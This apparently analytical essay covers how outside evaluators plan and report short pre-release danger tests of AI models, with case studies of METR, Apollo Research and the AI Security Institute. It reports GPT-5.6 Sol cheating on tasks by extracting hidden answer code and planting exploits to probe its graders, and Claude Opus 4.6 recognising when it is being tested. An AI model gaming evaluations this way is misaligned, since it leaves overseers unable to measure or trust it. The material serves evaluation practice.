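Changing one guessed loss tenfold raises the time given to chemical weapons from none to nearly all of the available days. The team can't resolve its disagreement over that loss in a five-day window, which is a good argument for setting a minimum. Reserving three days for chemical weapons reduces the expected value only from 5.4 to 5.1. Reserving three days for every domain reduces it to 4.3, though that figure leaves out anything the team gains by using the biological days to test safeguards.

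A three-day minimum gives little reassurance. Under the assumed curve, the team has only a 26 percent chance of finding a real chemical danger in that time, so finding nothing would lower its estimated probability of such a danger from 2 percent to about 1.5 percent. The minimum is mainly useful for catching a danger that is easy to find.

The short plan also depends on how quickly each kind of test works. If manipulation tests take twice as long to find a danger, the fifteen-day plan gives them more time, about 25 days instead of 21. The five-day plan gives them less, with 12 days for cyber, 2 for manipulation and 1 for chemical weapons. If each domain also has a startup cost, such small allocations may achieve nothing. With the original curve and three unproductive days per domain, putting all 15 days into cyber is worth 4.2, while splitting them between cyber and manipulation is worth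 3.8. A team with five days should seriously consider testing only one domain.

It could also decline to draw a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Giving no formal assessment was probably more useful to readers than a confident conclusion from an improvised test would have been.

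### A new checkpoint on day ten

Now suppose the team has its full fifteen days, but on the morning of day ten the developer replaces the model with a checkpoint that has had further training. The team has spent 44 person-days on testing and has 36 left: 16 for testing, 10 for analysis and the 10 in reserve.

Following the earlier rules for a changed checkpoint, it spends the reserve on repeats:

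| Repeat | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Fixed comparison set, which software grades | 2 |
| Cyber results near the threshold | 4 |
| "Low" results in chemical weapons | 3 |
| Refusals and safeguards | 1 |

The repeats take up most of days 10 and 11. The team moves most of the remaining tests to days 12 to 14, begins its analysis while they run, and still reports on day 15. The chemist has no free time left, so one sick day would force the team to drop some chemical tests.

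The evaluation's value after the new checkpoint depends on how much of the earlier work still applies. If all of it does, the value is 10.9, the same as if the team had spent the reserve on new tests. If half of each domain's earlier days still count, the value is 9.8. If none do, the team has in effect had 26 days with a new model, and the value falls to 7.4. A checkpoint that arrived on day 13 and made all the earlier work useless would leave only the 10 reserve days for testing, worth 4.1. The team therefore asks on day 9 which checkpoint is final, although the developer may not know.

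A late change is realistic. METR received its first GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint on November 4 and a second on November 7. It learned on November 11 that the second was final, and on November 12 that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on November 14. The bug notice came on the seventh of nine weekdays, equivalent to about day 12 of the fifteen-day plan.

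The results in METR's report come from after the bug notice, except where METR refers to an early checkpoint. Such a late repeat is possible because software can score most of METR's tasks. A chemist who has spent nine days reading transcripts can't repeat that work in two. The team should therefore have an automated version of its most important tests ready, even if experts judge the first round.

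Some slow work remains useful after the model changes. METR's reviewers had read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. The faults were in the tests, so the finding still applied to the final model. When METR left out the seven tasks, its estimate of the task length rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but its conclusion about risk didn't change.

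Failures by the earlier model are harder to reuse. METR also gave the model two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. It reported that the final model failed each project twice and an early checkpoint failed each three times. Five failures by the final model alone would put the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate for each project at 45 percent, but its two failures put the bound at 78 percent. The difference mattered little to METR, which used the projects as a rough check on its main results, but a chemical result in the fifteen-day plan could depend entirely on such a count.

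## Reporting what a short evaluation established

After a short evaluation, the team can honestly report for each domain that it found a danger, that a danger above a stated level is unlikely, or that it can't reach a conclusion.

A finding of danger needs the least testing. A single success on an important task can support it, once an expert has checked the transcript, even if the rest of the evaluation went badly. The report should state how much help the model had, because the developer's threshold may apply only to novices.

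A verdict that danger is unlikely needs to specify the level of danger it covers, such as a success rate or a kind of user. "The model is not dangerous" specifies no level, and no finite test could support it. If the test couldn't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, the verdict is "no determination".

Anthropic uses a similar scheme. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it may have crossed one. On the long virology tasks, a score below 50 percent rules the ability out, a score above 80 percent rules it in, and a score in between means that more evaluation is needed. Passing the rule-out mark means only that the test can no longer exclude the danger, so a model that passes it isn't necessarily dangerous.

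By February 2026, that had happened with most of Anthropic's automated biology tests for its higher threshold, which concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state programs. The automated tests ended in "no determination", so the company relied on expert red-teaming and trials with people. In one trial, participants with the model did about twice as well as those without it, but experts didn't broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded, from a few human studies and its own judgment, that the model was below the threshold and that its margin for such conclusions was narrowing.

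### What "we found nothing" leaves out

The sentence "The model completed none of the tasks" could describe any of these illustrative tests:

| Test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Verdict it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts at one task, ordinary model in a chat window | 26% | No determination, since refusals could explain the failures |
| 60 attempts spread over ten tasks, helpful-only model, basic scaffold | 5% on average, 39% for any one task | Danger unlikely on these tasks for users with basic tools |
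| 300 attempts spread over ten tasks, fine-tuned model, custom scaffold | 1% on average, 10% for any one task | Danger unlikely on these tasks even for well-equipped users |

Readers need to know the number of attempts and the elicitation method to interpret a result. The report should also give the number of attempts per task, because six failures on each of ten tasks can be reported as 60 failures, which sounds more reassuring.

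The AI Security Institute's findings on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in the system card, include most of this context. The institute tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, which concerns the model's own conduct rather than its misuse. It found no sabotage in its set of tasks. The summary gives the testing time, the older models used for comparison and the risks left untested, but not the number of runs. Without that number, readers can't work out how often the model could sabotage research and still show no sabotage in the test.

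Readers can easily miss omitted domains when a report groups several dangers under one heading. Anthropic's card has a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the company relied on partners for chemical evaluations and ran none itself. A US government agency runs the nuclear tests and shares only high-level results with Anthropic, which doesn't publish them. The card discloses all this, but a summary saying that Anthropic had tested for all four risks would omit these details.

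### Adequacy as a separate finding

The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon's test director to report on every major weapon, giving one opinion on whether the testing was adequate and another on whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director must also approve the adequacy of the test plan in writing before operational testing starts.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated the adequacy of testing in 26 evaluations, finding it adequate in 16, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Among the 11 systems whose effectiveness the office could assess, it found four effective, four partially effective and three ineffective. In ten of its 28 system reports, it lacked the data to judge at least one of effectiveness, suitability and survivability. It reported on the system's progress instead, so that missing data did not count as a pass or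 a failure.

Model evaluators could adopt the same separation. The defense sources don't propose this for AI, but several of DOT&E's reasons for finding a test inadequate apply directly to AI evaluations. Some tested systems didn't represent the ones troops would receive, just as an early checkpoint may not represent the released model. Other tests produced too little data or ran under unrealistic conditions. Before access begins, an evaluation team can write down what an adequate test of each domain requires: a minimum number of valid attempts, a level of elicitation that matches the threat, and a model close enough to the public release. It can then judge the test against that list before discussing the scores.

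| Finding on the test | If the model succeeded | If the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Danger found | Danger unlikely above the tested level |
| Partially adequate | Danger found, extent uncertain | Danger unlikely for the parts tested, no determination on the rest |
| Inadequate | Danger found, if an expert confirms the success | No determination |

The table treats success and failure differently because a poor test can much more easily miss an ability than show one the model lacks. False successes still occur, mostly through cheating or faulty grading, so an expert has to confirm each success.

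METR has applied the same distinction to a developer's argument. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. That finding didn't mean that the risk was high, because an inadequate argument can still reach the right conclusion.

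### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

In a short preliminary test of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no instances of egregious misalignment, meaning severe conflict between the model's behavior and what its developers intended. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo thought it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments. It gave no formal assessment, and it wrote in a joint statement with Anthropic that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

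That last sentence was the most useful part of the statement. Without it, anyone could have quoted the preliminary result as a pass.

The AI Security Institute also tested an early snapshot of the same model and did report findings. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier Claude models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Apollo, because the two organizations used different scenarios and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. When the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 62 and 72 percent for the earlier models and 50 percent for guessing.

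Both decisions are defensible. The institute had already run its tasks on older models, so it could at least report how the new one differed, and it listed evaluation awareness among its limitations. Apollo judged that it would have to develop new experiments first. The institute's readers got more information, but they had to read the limitations to avoid overrating it.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

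In June 2026, METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because its test gave three answers. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

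| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Seven months earlier, the same choice had changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about an hour. Discarding the attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR said it didn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

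METR could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate, which came from its standard method. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, the model would then have looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos. Publishing all three numbers showed that the ranking depended on the scoring rule.

It isn't clear that more access would have helped, since METR had the final checkpoint and could read the model's raw chain of thought. The evaluation's weakness was that the model could exploit the tasks.

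METR still assessed the risk and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using this outside evidence was reasonable, and METR was open about it, but the conclusion is less independent than a measurement by METR would have been. A forecast from the trend is also most likely to be wrong when there is an unusually large jump in ability.

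METR's verdict addresses only the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model doesn't reach High, the level below Critical, for self-improvement. METR's report doesn't confirm that claim. Anyone who cites an outside verdict should name the threshold it concerns.

### What developers disclose

Readers can check a conclusion only if the report describes the test behind it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits. The criteria cover the threat, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, results, human comparison and interpretation. A report should state which scores would rule an ability in or out, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before the test.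 It should also state how many runs they did, what would prove the conclusion wrong, how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. A developer can keep hazardous details out of the report without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party that vouches for them. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can score highly if it is thoroughly documented. The standard also doesn't fully cover red-teaming or uplift studies, which often decide the verdict.

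Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were not met by any. The unmet criteria included full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would prove the conclusion wrong. The best-documented benchmark in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with five of 19 for the best-documented benchmark in the Gemini report.

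OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. The test's designers at SecureBio later ran both models on the harder version they recommend, where a model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The o3 report did not mention that the easier format might have stopped distinguishing between the models, so readers had no warning that the equal scores could hide an improvement.

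All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard, so they show what developers disclosed unprompted, not whether developers would follow the standard. The Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 meets some of STREAM's criteria. It gives numerical rule-in and rule-out thresholds for the virology tasks and explains that its automated scores are the highest across several versions of the model. It describes elicitation more loosely, mentioning "various tools" and prompts that staff refined by studying failures. An outside team couldn't use that description to reproduce the test or judge how much more capability a better-equipped attacker might draw out of the model.

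Outside evaluators could shorten part of the disclosure by citing one of the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. But a team that had only six days of black-box access should say so rather than claim Level 1, which requires at least 20.

### Who may publish or edit the findings

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note on METR's independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Both sides informally understood that this review was only to check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

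The Pentagon's test director has much stronger rights. Congress must receive the director's report exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it, though the Secretary can attach comments. The U.S. Code also forbids a final decision on full production until the report has arrived.

Legal rights need someone to enforce them. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon's test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which the Pentagon called a security measure. The watchdog group POGO argues that removing them appears to break laws requiring that an unclassified annual report be written and published online. In mid-August, the files were still on the website for anyone who already had their addresses.

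AI evaluators can negotiate for a contract like the director's arrangement. The developer would get a fixed number of days to remove trade secrets and hazardous details, and could attach a reply, but couldn't alter the verdict or the finding on adequacy. If the developer won't agree, evaluators can at least publish the terms they worked under, as METR did.

Redactions need an explanation too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted, except where noted. That sentence tells readers whether the missing material matters. When Anthropic revised its report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original and the revised version, with an appendix on how the reviews differed, so readers could see what had changed.

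### Pressure for a clean result

A limited test can be mistaken for evidence that a model is safe, even if nobody falsifies anything. For example, the evaluators may write that they found no dangerous ability in four days of limited testing. The developer then shortens this to a sentence in the system card, and mentions in the launch announcement only that outside experts tested the model. Evaluators who depend on the developer for access to its next model have a reason not to complain. The developer benefits from being able to name the evaluator whatever the result, so a team that knows its test will be inadequate may do better to decline publicly, as Apollo did.

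Evaluators can make this kind of shortening harder by writing the summary themselves. Their contract can require the developer to quote an agreed summary in full or not mention the evaluation. The summary should give the finding on adequacy in the same sentence as the result, so that one is hard to quote without the other.

### Conclusions with conditions

A verdict can also depend on something the developer does later. In weapons testing, the Defense Department sometimes puts a system into use before the final decision on full production. The law then requires the director to report as soon as practicable, and the final decision still needs a separate report. An AI evaluator could likewise issue an interim verdict at release and a full one after more testing.

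A useful condition specifies a test, a date, who is responsible and what happens if they miss the date, as in "The evaluators will repeat the chemical tests with a custom scaffold by March 1, and if they can't, the developer will restrict chemical questions to verified users." "The developer should continue to monitor chemical risks" specifies none of these. Such conditions suit a model that the developer can still restrict or withdraw, but not one with open weights.

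Attaching conditions can also become routine. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E approved every test plan and broader test strategy except one of each, and it often attached conditions, including some about insufficient resources or too few planned tests. In the same year, it rated ten of 26 completed evaluations less than fully adequate. Those evaluations didn't necessarily come from the same plans, but the figures suggest that conditional approval doesn't ensure the missing work gets done.

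### Caveats that a decision-maker can use

Readers may object that a report with so many qualifications is useless. An executive days away from a release, or a minister with ten minutes to read, may reasonably conclude from a page of limitations that the evaluators learned nothing.

A summary needs only the caveats that could change a decision. The AI Security Institute warned that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. That caveat applies to every model in every behavioral test, so it can't help anyone choose between two courses of action. The institute also warned that it tested only a limited number of scenarios and one path to harm, which is more useful because someone could commission the missing tests. Caveats like the first can go in an appendix, for which McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template.

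Here is an illustrative summary for the test with 60 attempts, assuming that the team and the developer had agreed on a threshold of 10 percent:

> This model is probably below the agreed threshold for planning a chemical attack, but the test was only partly adequate. The model completed none of ten planning tasks in 60 attempts, so its average success rate on them is probably below 5 percent. The evaluators used a helpful-only version with a basic scaffold and no fine-tuning. They did not test laboratory troubleshooting. The developer should keep its chemical filters on at release and give the evaluators access to test troubleshooting within 30 days. If it misses that date, it should treat the model as over the threshold. This finding no longer applies if the developer trains the model further or lets users fine-tune it.

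That is a little over 100 words, and the executive can act on it by Thursday. The 39 percent bound for a single task belongs in the appendix unless success on one of the ten tasks would be enough for an attack. In that case, the bound should replace the average.

A finding of "no determination" needs a recommendation even more, because a busy reader will otherwise take it as permission to proceed. If the chemist had managed only ten attempts, the summary could be shorter: "The evaluators can't tell whether this model is over the chemical threshold. Until someone completes an adequate test, the developer should apply the safeguards it would use for a model over the threshold."
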